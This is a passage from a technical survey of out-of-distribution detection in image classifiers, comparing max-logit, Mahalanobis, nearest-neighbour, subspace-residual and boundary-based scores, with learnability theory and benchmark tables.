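In every row, the oracle detector extracted much more information from the ordinary representation than the max logit did. With the hybrid networks, an ideal score would improve detection by 0.196 on CIFAR-10 and 0.104 on CIFAR-100, while an ideal representation would add only a further 0.014 and 0.029. Garrepalli concludes that research should concentrate on scoring, but that representations also need work as the number of known classes grows.

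That conclusion relies on the hybrid networks. The Familiarity Hypothesis is about ordinary classifiers, and for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the gap due to the representation was 0.082, compared with 0.129 for the score, so both limited detection. In the hybrid networks, the max logit also benefited little from a richer representation. Training to reconstruct the image raised the oracle's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.905 to 0.983 but the max logit's by only 0.011, even though the oracle's gain shows that the encoder had kept much more information that distinguishes the novel classes.

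CIFAR-100 is harder to interpret, because even the oracle encoder reached only 0.857. Garrepalli suggests that with more known classes, a novel class is more likely to share features with one of them, and the shared features may obscure the new ones. This seems to conflict with Dietterich and Guyer's result that training on additional classes improves detection, but they could both be true, since additional classes give the network more features as well as more known classes that resemble the novel ones. The CIFAR-100 networks also classified only about 56 to 58% of images correctly, so better networks might have captured more information for the oracle to use.

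The oracle was trained on the same novel classes that appeared in the test, so a high AUROC shows that the representation distinguishes those classes, but not that anyone could have found the difference without examples of them. A low AUROC may just mean that the oracle was poor. Using the same activations from one of the CIFAR-10 networks, an oracle that chose between "known" and "novel" reached 0.895, while one that also had to name the known class reached 0.786.

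### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. Telling a cat from an aeroplane or a truck doesn't require any of the features that tell a cat from a dog. When they showed the network dogs, a two-dimensional map of its representations placed them almost entirely on top of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a similar experiment, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with confidence indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks.

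These demonstrations don't prove that the information was gone. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other dimensions, and Mahalanobis distance could miss a difference that an oracle would find. Li and colleagues did use an oracle on larger networks. For each combination of four ImageNet-trained networks and three collections of OOD pictures, they trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD representations and tested it on pictures it had not seen. The collections were ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes outside the usual 1,000, Textures, and iNaturalist, which shows wild species.

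They then split the error of Mahalanobis distance into parts. If $A_{\text{Maha}}$ is its AUROC, $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the oracle's, and $A_{\text{select}}$ is the AUROC that Mahalanobis distance achieves when it uses only the most helpful directions in the representation, then

$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = (1 - A_{\text{oracle}}) + (A_{\text{select}} - A_{\text{Maha}}) + (A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{select}})$$

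The term $1 - A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the error from *indistinguishable features*, which Li and colleagues call irreducible because the representations overlap. The term $A_{\text{select}} - A_{\text{Maha}}$ is the error from *irrelevant features*, which add noise to the distance without helping detect the novelty. The remaining term covers all other error. To find the helpful directions, Li and colleagues computed the principal components (the directions in which the data vary most) of the combined ID and OOD representations and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number worked best.

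Selecting directions this way raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, a newer type of network, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

Irrelevant features can make a detector much less accurate. Suppose a representation has 100 independent features, each of which varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for known pictures, and a novel class shifts only one of them, by 3. A detector that uses only the shifted feature reaches an AUROC of 0.97. One that uses the distance from the centre across all 100 features reaches about 0.67, because the random variation in the other 99 obscures the shift. Ignoring those 99 would help with this class, but a different novel class might shift one of them instead, and the detector would then do no better than chance.

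Li and colleagues found this problem in real networks. For one of the vision transformers, the 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD made ImageNet-OOD easier to detect but Textures and iNaturalist harder. So a representation can contain the information without a detector being able to use it, because choosing the right directions requires knowing something about the novelty. This also weakens Garrepalli's advice to concentrate on scoring, since it may be impossible to close part of the gap found with the oracles using any score developed without examples of the novel classes.

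Larger networks help, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared 12 models, up to the largest DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on an enormous collection of internet pictures. On ImageNet-OOD, the max logit's FPR95 fell from 80.4% with a ResNet-50 to 44.8% with this model. Yet the oracle's error was still over 5%, and the best of six ordinary scores still performed much worse than the oracle.

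That 5% may not be irreducible. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a more flexible oracle might separate the groups better with a curved one. The figure also covers only the network's final representation, and earlier layers might contain more information. Still, an oracle AUROC of about 0.95 means that the representation holds most of the information needed for this task, which is reasonably encouraging for Dietterich's proposal to train on as much as possible.

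However, broad training makes it harder to say what counts as novel. Some models in a wider comparison were trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures. Their AUROCs rose sharply while their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet hardly changed. Their training had already included the supposedly novel classes, so their results are weak evidence of how well they would detect classes that nobody has photographed.

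### Ensembles and epistemic uncertainty

Another proposal is to measure how unsure the network is about what it has learned. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the data themselves, as when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell a cat from a dog. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little data to know which of several possible models is right. A *deep ensemble* estimates it by training several networks separately and comparing their answers, while Bayesian methods use a probability distribution over a network's parameters $\Theta$, called the posterior once the training data have shaped it. In either case, the total uncertainty about the label $y$ of a picture $x$ divides into two terms:

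$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[H(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big] + I(y; \Theta)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models, and the epistemic part is the mutual information $I$, which measures their disagreement. For example, if two networks both give a picture a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a truck, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network is certain the picture is a cat and the other is certain it is a truck, their average prediction is still 50-50, but the whole bit is epistemic.

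If both networks are certain that a dog is a cat, both terms are zero. We would expect this after training on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. An ensemble has several encoders, so one member may keep a detail that another drops. But they all learn from the same pictures and labels, which don't require any of them to learn how cats differ from dogs. A Bayesian method that places its distribution only on the final layer has just one encoder. Two pictures with the same activations therefore get the same predictions from every possible final layer, and so the same uncertainty.

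Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty reflects how well the data determine the model's parameters, not whether an input is OOD. As the ID data grow without limit, the posterior narrows and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though inputs from novel classes can still appear. They tested this with a Bayesian final layer on a ResNet-18 trained to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection worsened and approached that of a single network with no epistemic uncertainty.

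Defenders reply that epistemic uncertainty should rise as an input moves away from the training data, however many data there are. The simplest Bayesian linear model bears this out. With a prior variance of 1 for every weight and a noise variance of 1, the uncertainty about the weights after $n$ pictures is

$$\Sigma_n = \Big(I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is now the identity matrix. If a wing feature is zero in every training picture, it adds nothing to the sum, and the variance of its weight stays at 1 after a million pictures. A winged elephant that activates this feature at 3 adds $3^2 \times 1 = 9$ to the variance of the prediction. So the argument that uncertainty vanishes holds only for directions that the training data cover, and here the alarm comes from something present in the picture, which is what the broad reading of the question asks for.

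This reply works only if the encoder has a wing feature, so the method still depends on the representation. Nothing in training on wingless animals would lead an encoder to learn one. Broader training may produce one, but training pictures would probably activate most of the encoder's features at least slightly, and the uncertainty would then shrink, as Li and colleagues found.

Some defenders change what the network predicts. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) presents a network that assigns belief to sets of classes, such as "cat or truck", as well as to single classes, and reports better OOD detection than traditional approaches. Belief in a set can represent ignorance that ordinary probabilities do not show. But the sets contain only known classes, and a network shown a dog still needs some feature of the dog to keep it from choosing "cat".

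### When detection is learnable

All these results concern particular networks. Learning theory asks whether any algorithm could succeed if it saw only ID data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the error of a classifier $h$ as

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on ID inputs, $R^{\text{out}}$ is its error on OOD inputs, and $\alpha$ is the unknown share of OOD inputs. OOD detection is *learnable* for a collection of possible ID and OOD distributions if some algorithm, given enough ID data, gets as close as we like to the lowest error that the available classifiers allow. It must do so for every pair of distributions in the collection and every value of $\alpha$ below 1.

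A necessary condition is that

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where inf means the lowest value that the classifiers can reach or approach. In words, handling both kinds of input together must cost nothing compared with handling each separately. The condition fails whenever the ID and OOD distributions overlap and the available classifiers could bring the error on either one, taken alone, down to zero. Suppose 20% of known pictures and 20% of novel pictures are drawn from the same lookalikes. Accepting all the lookalikes costs $0.2\alpha$, and rejecting them costs $0.2(1-\alpha)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 we should accept them, and if it is 0.9 we should reject them, but the training data look the same in both cases.

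Fang and colleagues conclude that detection isn't learnable over all possible pairs of distributions if the available classifiers include at least two that separate known from novel inputs differently.

AUROC doesn't depend on $\alpha$, but when the known and novel data overlap, the best score can still depend on where the novel data lie. In the earlier example of two bell curves, with the known data centred on 0 and the novel data on +2, the best score is $x$, with an AUROC of 0.92. If the novel data were centred on −2 instead, the best score would be $-x$. Someone who has seen only the known data can't tell which applies. Using the distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.86 in both cases, while choosing the wrong direction gives 0.08. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the best ranking for every pair of distributions if at least two of the available rankings order some pair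 of inputs differently.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap, over all pairs of distributions with disjoint *supports* (roughly, the regions where their data can occur). This happens when the classifiers have a finite VC dimension, when for any given input at least one of them would flag it as novel, and when there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept as known. VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, and a finite value normally guarantees learnability in ordinary classification.

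They also show that, for detectors built from fully connected networks, detection is learnable over all pairs with disjoint supports if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but this gives little practical assurance because the number of possible CIFAR pictures has 7,399 digits.

In a more useful case, there are finitely many possible ID distributions and the input space is bounded. Detection is then learnable if and only if the classifiers are *compatible* with the data. This means that for each ID distribution and any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, one classifier comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible ID error and, for every OOD distribution that might accompany that ID distribution, within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible OOD error. Fang and colleagues conclude from their results that no one should expect one detector to work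 everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, in which one sample size is enough for every pair of distributions in the collection, from *non-uniform* learnability, in which the algorithm always finishes but may need far more data for some pairs than for others. The table gives their results for data in ordinary $n$-dimensional space when the ID and OOD supports are disjoint and any classifier is allowed.

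| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID support also has a diameter below a known limit $R$ |
| The ID density, or the OOD density, is Hölder continuous with known constants | Yes | Yes, if the ID support also has a diameter below a known limit $R$ |
| The ID support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
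| The ID support is convex and the ID data have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even with a limit on the diameter |

A density $f$ is Hölder continuous if $|f(x) - f(y)| \le C\lVert x - y\rVert^{\gamma}$ for some constants $C$ and $\gamma$, so it can't change too abruptly. If the OOD density is zero throughout the known region, it must also be low just outside, so few novelties can lie close to the known data. A support is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In that case the algorithm can accept everything between training examples, but this fails if nearly all the data lie on the region's outer edge.

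The negative result for disjoint supports also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would suffice whenever a perfect detector exists. The counterexample uses classifiers that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. Their VC dimension is 1, but a finite sample of known numbers doesn't reveal which number is the exception. Learning can sometimes succeed even when the supports overlap under Garov and Chaudhuri's definitions, which let the algorithm know $\alpha$ in advance.

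Apart from the convex case, the positive results depend on constants that someone must supply in advance. The distance $\tau$ is how close a novelty may come to the known data, so setting it requires an assumption about novelties. Given $\tau$, the algorithm draws a ball of radius $\tau$ around every training example, accepts inputs inside any ball and flags the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and with enough data it rejects almost no known ones.

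These theorems apply to whatever space the detector works in, so the encoder matters. People can usually tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, but an encoder trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gives them overlapping representations, and the theorems rule out success for a detector that uses those representations. Garov and Chaudhuri observe that a suitably trained network can instead separate ID and OOD data in its representation space, where the ball algorithm amounts to a threshold on the distance to the nearest training example.

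## Can distances and geometry in feature space detect novelty?

Measuring the distance to the nearest training example is one of the oldest ways to find outliers. The detector stores the representation $z_i$ of every training picture and gives a new representation $z$ the score

$$A(z) = \min_i \lVert z - z_i \rVert$$

where a large value signals an anomaly. Dietterich notes that averaging over the $k$ nearest examples makes this score more robust. *Local Outlier Factor* also divides by the neighbours' distances to their own neighbours, so a gap that would be ordinary in a sparse region counts as strange in a dense one. *Isolation Forest* splits the data repeatedly at random values of randomly chosen features and counts how many splits it takes to separate a point from the rest. An outlier usually takes few.

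None of these scores requires a class feature to respond weakly, so on the narrow reading they avoid relying on the absence of familiarity. But they did very badly on the features of an ordinary classifier.

### Why plain outlier detection failed

Dietterich reports a test with 80 known and 20 novel classes from CIFAR-100. Isolation Forest reached an AUROC of 0.51 and Local Outlier Factor 0.44, where random guessing would give 0.5. The max logit reached 0.72 and max softmax 0.67.

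Outlier detection assumes that anomalies lie away from the normal data, but many novel pictures lie between the known classes, as Dietterich and Guyer's map of activations shows. Suppose one class has representations around −10, another has representations around +10, and a novel picture lands at 0. The average of the known data is also 0, so a detector that measures distance from the average would rate the novel picture as the most normal of all.

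If the middle were empty, nearest-neighbour distance would still detect a novel picture there, so this can't be the whole explanation. The middle is probably not empty, since blurred or badly lit pictures of known classes also activate features weakly. Many other novel pictures fall onto clusters of known ones, where every kind of distance is small. Overlap doesn't explain everything, though, because Garrepalli's oracle reached about 0.80 with the same numbers of known and novel classes.

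A nearest-neighbour detector from 2022, usually called KNN, first divides every representation by its length:

$$A_k(z) = \left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{z_{(k)}}{\lVert z_{(k)}\rVert} \right\rVert$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training example after this rescaling. A weakly activated picture no longer sits in the middle, and only the proportions among its activations matter. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested KNN on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the novel data. It reached an AUROC of 0.897, ahead of max softmax at 0.872. When they swapped the two data sets, KNN fell behind, with 0.770 against 0.785.

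### Distance to the nearest class

Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored pictures with a summary of each class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced it as a detector for trained classifiers. They compute the average representation $\mu_k$ of each class, subtract from every training picture the average of its class, and measure how the remaining differences vary together. This gives one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The squared distance to class $k$ is

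$$\mathrm{MD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k) = \sum_i \frac{\left[u_i^\top (z-\mu_k)\right]^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where the $u_i$ are the directions in which the data vary independently and the $\lambda_i$ are the variances in those directions. The anomaly score is the smallest of these distances over all classes.

Dividing by the variance makes a small deviation count heavily in directions where normal pictures hardly differ. For example, if a single class is centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the centre. But the squared Mahalanobis distance of (2, 0) is 4/4 = 1, which is unremarkable, while that of (0, 2) is 4/0.25 = 16.

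The distance is closely related to the max logit. Lee and colleagues assume that the representations of each class follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. If the classes are also equally common, Bayes' rule then produces a softmax classifier with the logits

$$\ell_k = \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - \tfrac12\, \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

Multiplying out the squared distance gives

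$$\min_k \mathrm{MD}_k(z) = z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z \;-\; 2\max_k \ell_k$$

The second term is the max logit again. The first is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and doesn't affect the classifier's answer. It measures total activation, and it can grow when a picture activates something that no class uses. A real network satisfies these assumptions only roughly, but the equation shows where a distance could include evidence that the max logit lacks.

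In the original experiments, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had to reject photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Scoring images by distance gave an AUROC of 0.939 and an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 0.899 and 67.5% for max softmax. Lee and colleagues then adjusted the pixels of each picture slightly to shrink its distance, and combined distances from many layers of the network. Together, these changes raised AUROC to 0.991 and cut FPR95 to 3.6%.

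However, combining the layers requires a weight for each, which Lee and colleagues set by training a small classifier on validation samples. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, ran the full method on a network trained on CIFAR-100, with pictures from a reduced ImageNet as the anomalies. AUROC was 0.974 in the standard test but 0.719 when the detector had not seen that kind of anomaly during tuning. Much of the advantage therefore came from tuning on the kind of anomaly used in the test.

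### Directions the classifier ignores

Kamoi and Kobayashi also examined which directions in feature space help detect novelty. They ordered the 512 directions of a CIFAR-10 network from highest to lowest variance. The first nine held about 70% of the variance. Classifying pictures with those nine alone was 94.1% accurate, as good as using all 512. Using the other 503 gave 20.5% accuracy, about twice the rate of guessing.

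The ranking was reversed for detecting house numbers. The nine high-variance directions reached an AUROC of 0.881, while the other 503 reached 0.941, slightly better than the full distance. A version that ignored the class labels and measured distance from the average of all the training data did just as well as the original. The detector was therefore relying mostly on information that was of little use for classification. This is a clear exception to the Familiarity Hypothesis but doesn't contradict it, because the hypothesis is about the max logit.

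Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found nearly the opposite for novel classes that resemble the known ones. When they used CIFAR-10 as the novel data for a network trained on CIFAR-100, only the 120 directions of highest variance distinguished known and novel images. The remaining directions gave both groups similar distances, which is the problem of irrelevant features from the previous section. They also reproduced this problem with simulated data in which known and novel classes differed in a single direction, where Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.831.

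Their remedy, *relative Mahalanobis distance*, fits one more Gaussian to all the training data without regard to class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(z) = \mathrm{MD}_k(z) - (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

In a direction where all the classes have the same average, the two Gaussians nearly coincide and their contributions cancel, leaving the contributions from directions that separate the known classes. The AUROC rose to 1 in the simulation and from 0.749 to 0.810 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, just above max softmax at 0.801.

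The two studies are compatible because they test different kinds of anomalies. House numbers differ from photographs of animals and vehicles in their overall image statistics, and such differences can change the representation along almost any direction. A novel animal photographed in the same style as the known ones changes it along few of the idle directions. Relative Mahalanobis distance helps detect the novel animal by discarding the evidence that exposed the house numbers, so it succeeds on near-OOD data by relying more on the features of known classes.

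Ren and colleagues also tracked both distances while a network learned to classify bacterial DNA. Between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of ordinary Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative distance improved along with accuracy. Evidently, training that improves a classifier can make distances in its feature space less useful for detecting novelty, at least in the directions that classification doesn't need.

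### Measuring what lies outside the main subspace

Several methods isolate the idle directions instead of weighting them. They find the few directions in which the training data vary most, treat these as the main subspace, and measure how much of a new representation lies outside it. If the columns of $P$ are the main directions, the part left over is the *residual*:

$$r(z) = z - PP^\top z$$

Suppose all the normal data lie on the plane $c = 0$ in a space with coordinates $(a, b, c)$. The point (0.1, 0.2, 3) has a squared residual of $3^2 = 9$. The point (50, 50, 0) has a residual of zero because it lies on the plane, even if it is far from every training example. A residual can therefore detect a small amount of a feature that the normal data lack, but it misses an extreme amount of a familiar one.

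ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the residual with the classifier's logits to reduce this blindness. It turns the length of the residual into the logit of an imaginary extra class, $v = \alpha \lVert r(z)\rVert$, and chooses $\alpha$ so that $v$ matches the max logit on average over the training data. The anomaly score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

$$\text{ViM}(z) = \frac{e^{v}}{e^{v} + \sum_k e^{\ell_k}}$$

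This probability rises when the residual is large and also when the logits for all familiar classes are low, so ViM mixes evidence of something extra with the absence of familiar features.

NECO starts from *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears when training continues long after a classifier has learned its training set. The pictures of each class shrink towards their class average, the averages spread out evenly, and the classifier's weights line up with them. Known pictures then lie almost entirely within a small subspace. NECO measures the share of a picture's length inside it:

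$$\text{NECO}(z) = \frac{\lVert P^\top z\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

A low share indicates an anomaly. The point (50, 50, 0) scores 1 and (0.1, 0.2, 3) scores about 0.07. In practice, NECO often multiplies this share by the max logit, so the score depends on familiarity again.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, obtain the subspace without any training pictures. Their method, ClaFR, applies singular value decomposition to the classifier's weights, which orders directions by how strongly the weights use them. It keeps enough of the main directions to cover about 90% of the total. It then rescales each representation to length one, projects it onto those directions and measures the error in rebuilding the original. ClaFR needed about 12 MiB of memory and 0.012 milliseconds per picture, compared with about 20 GiB of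 stored features and 8.26 milliseconds for KNN.

The squared length of a representation is the sum of two parts:

$$\lVert z\rVert^2 = \lVert P^\top z\rVert^2 + \lVert r(z)\rVert^2$$

When every representation is rescaled to length one, the residual is large exactly when the familiar part is small. Wang and colleagues simplify their score to the length of the familiar part, $\lVert P^\top z\rVert$, and flag pictures for which it is small. Their method therefore measures missing familiar content, even though it sounds like a search for unexplained content. Without the rescaling, the two parts can change independently, so a picture can have both a normal familiar part and a large residual.

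On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a contrastive method, ClaFR had an FPR95 of 17.3% on Textures, a collection of close-up surface patterns, compared with 42.3% for the max logit and 35.7% for ViM. On SUN, a collection of scene photographs, ClaFR had an FPR95 of 43.5%, compared with 51.0% for the max logit and 76.0% for ViM. But with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, ClaFR accepted 87.5% of the novel pictures, more than the max logit's 82.1%.

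### Decision boundaries and diversity

Another geometric idea is that a classifier places novel pictures close to the boundaries between classes. The Fast Decision Boundary based Detector, fDBD, estimates the distance from a picture's representation to the boundary between the predicted class $\hat y$ and each other class, averages these distances, and divides by the distance from the training average $\mu_0$:

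$$\text{fDBD}(z) = \frac{1}{(C-1)\,\lVert z-\mu_0\rVert}\sum_{k\neq \hat y}\frac{\ell_{\hat y}-\ell_k}{\lVert w_{\hat y}-w_k\rVert}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. A small value signals an anomaly. The numerator is the lead of the winning logit over its rivals, so this part of the score is still familiarity with one class compared with the others. The denominator can respond to something extra, because any activation that moves the picture away from the training average lowers the score, whether or not a class uses it.

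Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, replaced the estimated boundary with examples on its far side. For each other class, their method finds a *counterfactual*, a nearby representation that the network would assign to that class, and measures the distance to it. On CIFAR-100, one version had an average FPR95 of 13.8%, compared with 51.4% for fDBD. On CIFAR-10, the same version did worse than fDBD, with 29.5% compared with 23.8%. Most of the other detectors they tested did worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so the opposite pattern here needs an explanation before anyone relies on the large gain. All four anomaly datasets, which included house numbers and textures, were also far-OOD.

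The Vendi Novelty Score asks how much a new picture would add to the diversity of a class. Pasarkar and Dieng rescale each representation to a vector $h$ of length one and summarise class $c$, with $N_c$ training pictures, by the matrix

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i h_i^\top$$

The detector measures the diversity of the class as $1/\mathrm{Tr}(\rho_c^2)$, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This equals 1 if all the pictures point in the same direction and grows as they spread out. The novelty $\Delta_c$ of a picture is the increase in the logarithm of this diversity when the picture joins the class. The detector then adds up $N_c\,\Delta_c$ over the classes with the highest predicted probabilities, giving more weight to the more probable ones, and sometimes subtracts a similar score for the whole training set.

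This sounds like a direct measure of newness, but the version that Pasarkar and Dieng use keeps only the strongest direction $u_c$ of each class, along with its strength $\lambda_c$. Their own approximation for large classes is

$$N_c\,\Delta_c \approx 2 - \frac{2\,(u_c^\top h)^2}{\lambda_c}$$

A picture scores about 0 if it is as well aligned with the class as the class's average training picture, and 2 if it is at right angles to the main direction. Two pictures with the same alignment get the same score, whatever else they contain. The score therefore measures familiarity with a class by angle, so it fails even the narrow test.

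It can still be a good detector. Averaged over three ImageNet networks and five sets of anomalies, its FPR95 was 39.0%, compared with 45.1% for relative Mahalanobis distance on rescaled features. It did about as well when Pasarkar and Dieng used only 1% of the training data, since a single direction per class is easy to estimate.

### When distances do well

Detection performance depends on both the type of anomaly and the type of network. The table shows Müller and Hein's FPR95 results for several scores on SwinV2-B, a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. SSB-hard and NINCO contain near-OOD classes, and the other three datasets are far-OOD. Mahalanobis++ uses representations rescaled to length one.

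| Novel pictures | Max logit | KNN | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 52.6% | 82.3% | 75.7% | 81.4% | 62.0% |
| NINCO (near) | 38.6% | 57.2% | 50.4% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| Textures (far) | 47.7% | 35.4% | 35.4% | 41.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenImages-O (far) | 24.6% | 18.5% | 15.4% | 23.2% | 9.7% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 13.0% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 1.6% |

KNN, ViM and ordinary Mahalanobis distance all did better than the max logit on every far-OOD collection and worse on both near-OOD collections. Distances work particularly well for detecting textures. A picture of cracked paint or woven cloth has no object that could resemble a known class, but it may strongly activate detectors for fine patterns.

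Rescaling helped on all five collections, which Müller and Hein attribute to the original representations fitting the Gaussian model poorly. If the representations followed Gaussians with a shared covariance, their lengths would vary little within a class. In SwinV2-B they varied widely, both within and between classes, which inflated the shared covariance. Rescaling reduced a measure of how far the variances of individual classes depart from the shared one from 0.26 to 0.12. For a vision transformer whose lengths already behaved as the Gaussian model predicts, rescaling slightly worsened the average FPR95, from 25.7% to 28.3%.

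Rescaling otherwise helped very consistently, lowering the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 models. On the contrastively trained ResNet-50, where the ordinary distance had done no better than guessing, it lowered FPR95 to 44.5%. It also helped on artificial images, which included 17 kinds of noise and simple patterns. The ordinary distance accepted more than 10% of the examples for 10 of these kinds with SwinV2-B, and for 14 with another transformer. The rescaled distance accepted no more than 10% for any kind on either network.

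These results matter for the Familiarity Hypothesis because rescaling removes differences in the overall strength of activations. If an ordinary elephant has activations (3, 3, 2) and a faint one has (1.5, 1.5, 1), the two are identical after rescaling. Mahalanobis++ therefore can't detect a novelty from overall weakness in the activations, yet it did better than the max logit on average. It must be using the pattern of activations, which may include familiar features that are weak relative to the rest.

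Distances work better in large networks, but size and accuracy don't guarantee good detection. The best average result for Mahalanobis++ was 17.7%, with one of the largest and most accurate models. In *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) compared many pretrained models on the same five collections and found that models more than 10 percentage points more accurate than others often detected novelties no better. Relative Mahalanobis distance helped most with models that had been trained on a broad collection but not trained further on ImageNet itself. One such transformer detected novelties best when the distance used only the lower-variance half of its feature directions, while other models needed nearly all of theirs.

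Fine-tuning, which means further training on the known classes, can change the results greatly. When Ren and colleagues tested a vision transformer that had only had its broad training, ordinary Mahalanobis distance scored 0.672 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and the relative version scored 0.799. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the scores were 0.944 for the ordinary version and 0.931 for the relative one. But as with the models trained on ImageNet-21K, the broad training had very probably included most of the "novel" classes.

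To predict which models would work, Janiak and colleagues combined two properties of the known data: how many directions the data occupy around a typical point, and how quickly the variance within classes falls off from one direction to the next. Across models, the product of the two had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the error of Mahalanobis distance. They also replaced full rescaling of the representation $z$ with an adjustable version, $z / \lVert z\rVert^{\beta}$, where $\beta = 0$ leaves $z$ unchanged and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. A simple regression could choose $\beta$ using only the known data, and usually did better than fixing it at 0 or 1. Slides for the study's 2026 version, *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, list the limits of this approach: it covers only image models with ImageNet as the known data, and it uses one $\beta$ for each model, whatever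 the anomalies.

### The elephant again

To apply the distances to the three test cases, we give the network a fourth feature, for wings. Ordinary elephants have average activations of (3, 3, 2, 0) for ears, trunk, legs and wings. The first three activations each have a variance of 1, and the wing activation has a variance of 0.25. About 95% of ordinary elephants would have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 9.5, which we use as the threshold. The residual measures what lies outside the three elephant features, and the wing feature has no weight in the logit.

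| Picture | Activations | Max logit | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elephant | (3, 3, 2, 0) | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Novel animal | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| Elephant half behind a wall | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| Elephant with wings | (3, 3, 2, 3) | 14 | 36 | 9 |
| Elephant beside the novel animal | (3, 3, 2, 0) | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Mahalanobis distance detects the winged elephant, which the max logit misses, but it still wrongly flags the half-hidden one because it counts a missing trunk as a deviation. Missing parts don't affect the residual, so it correctly accepts the half-hidden elephant, but it also misses the novel animal, which has only features that elephants have. In a real picture, the wall would activate features of its own, and the residual might flag the picture if walls were rare in the training data.

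Neither score detects the novel animal beside the elephant. If the network averaged over the picture instead of taking each feature's best match, the activations would be (2, 1.5, 2, 0) and the squared distance would be 3.25, still well below the threshold. If the novel animal had wings, taking the best match would detect them, but we could not determine from the score which animal they belonged to.

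An unscaled residual registers something new, although it is also a misfit in the sense that the training data define the subspace. It grows only when the picture activates a direction that normal pictures don't activate, and the absence of a familiar part can't produce it. This meets the workable version of the broad test, which requires something present in the picture to support the verdict. The case is weaker once we rescale representations to length one, because the same wings can also count as a smaller share of familiar content.

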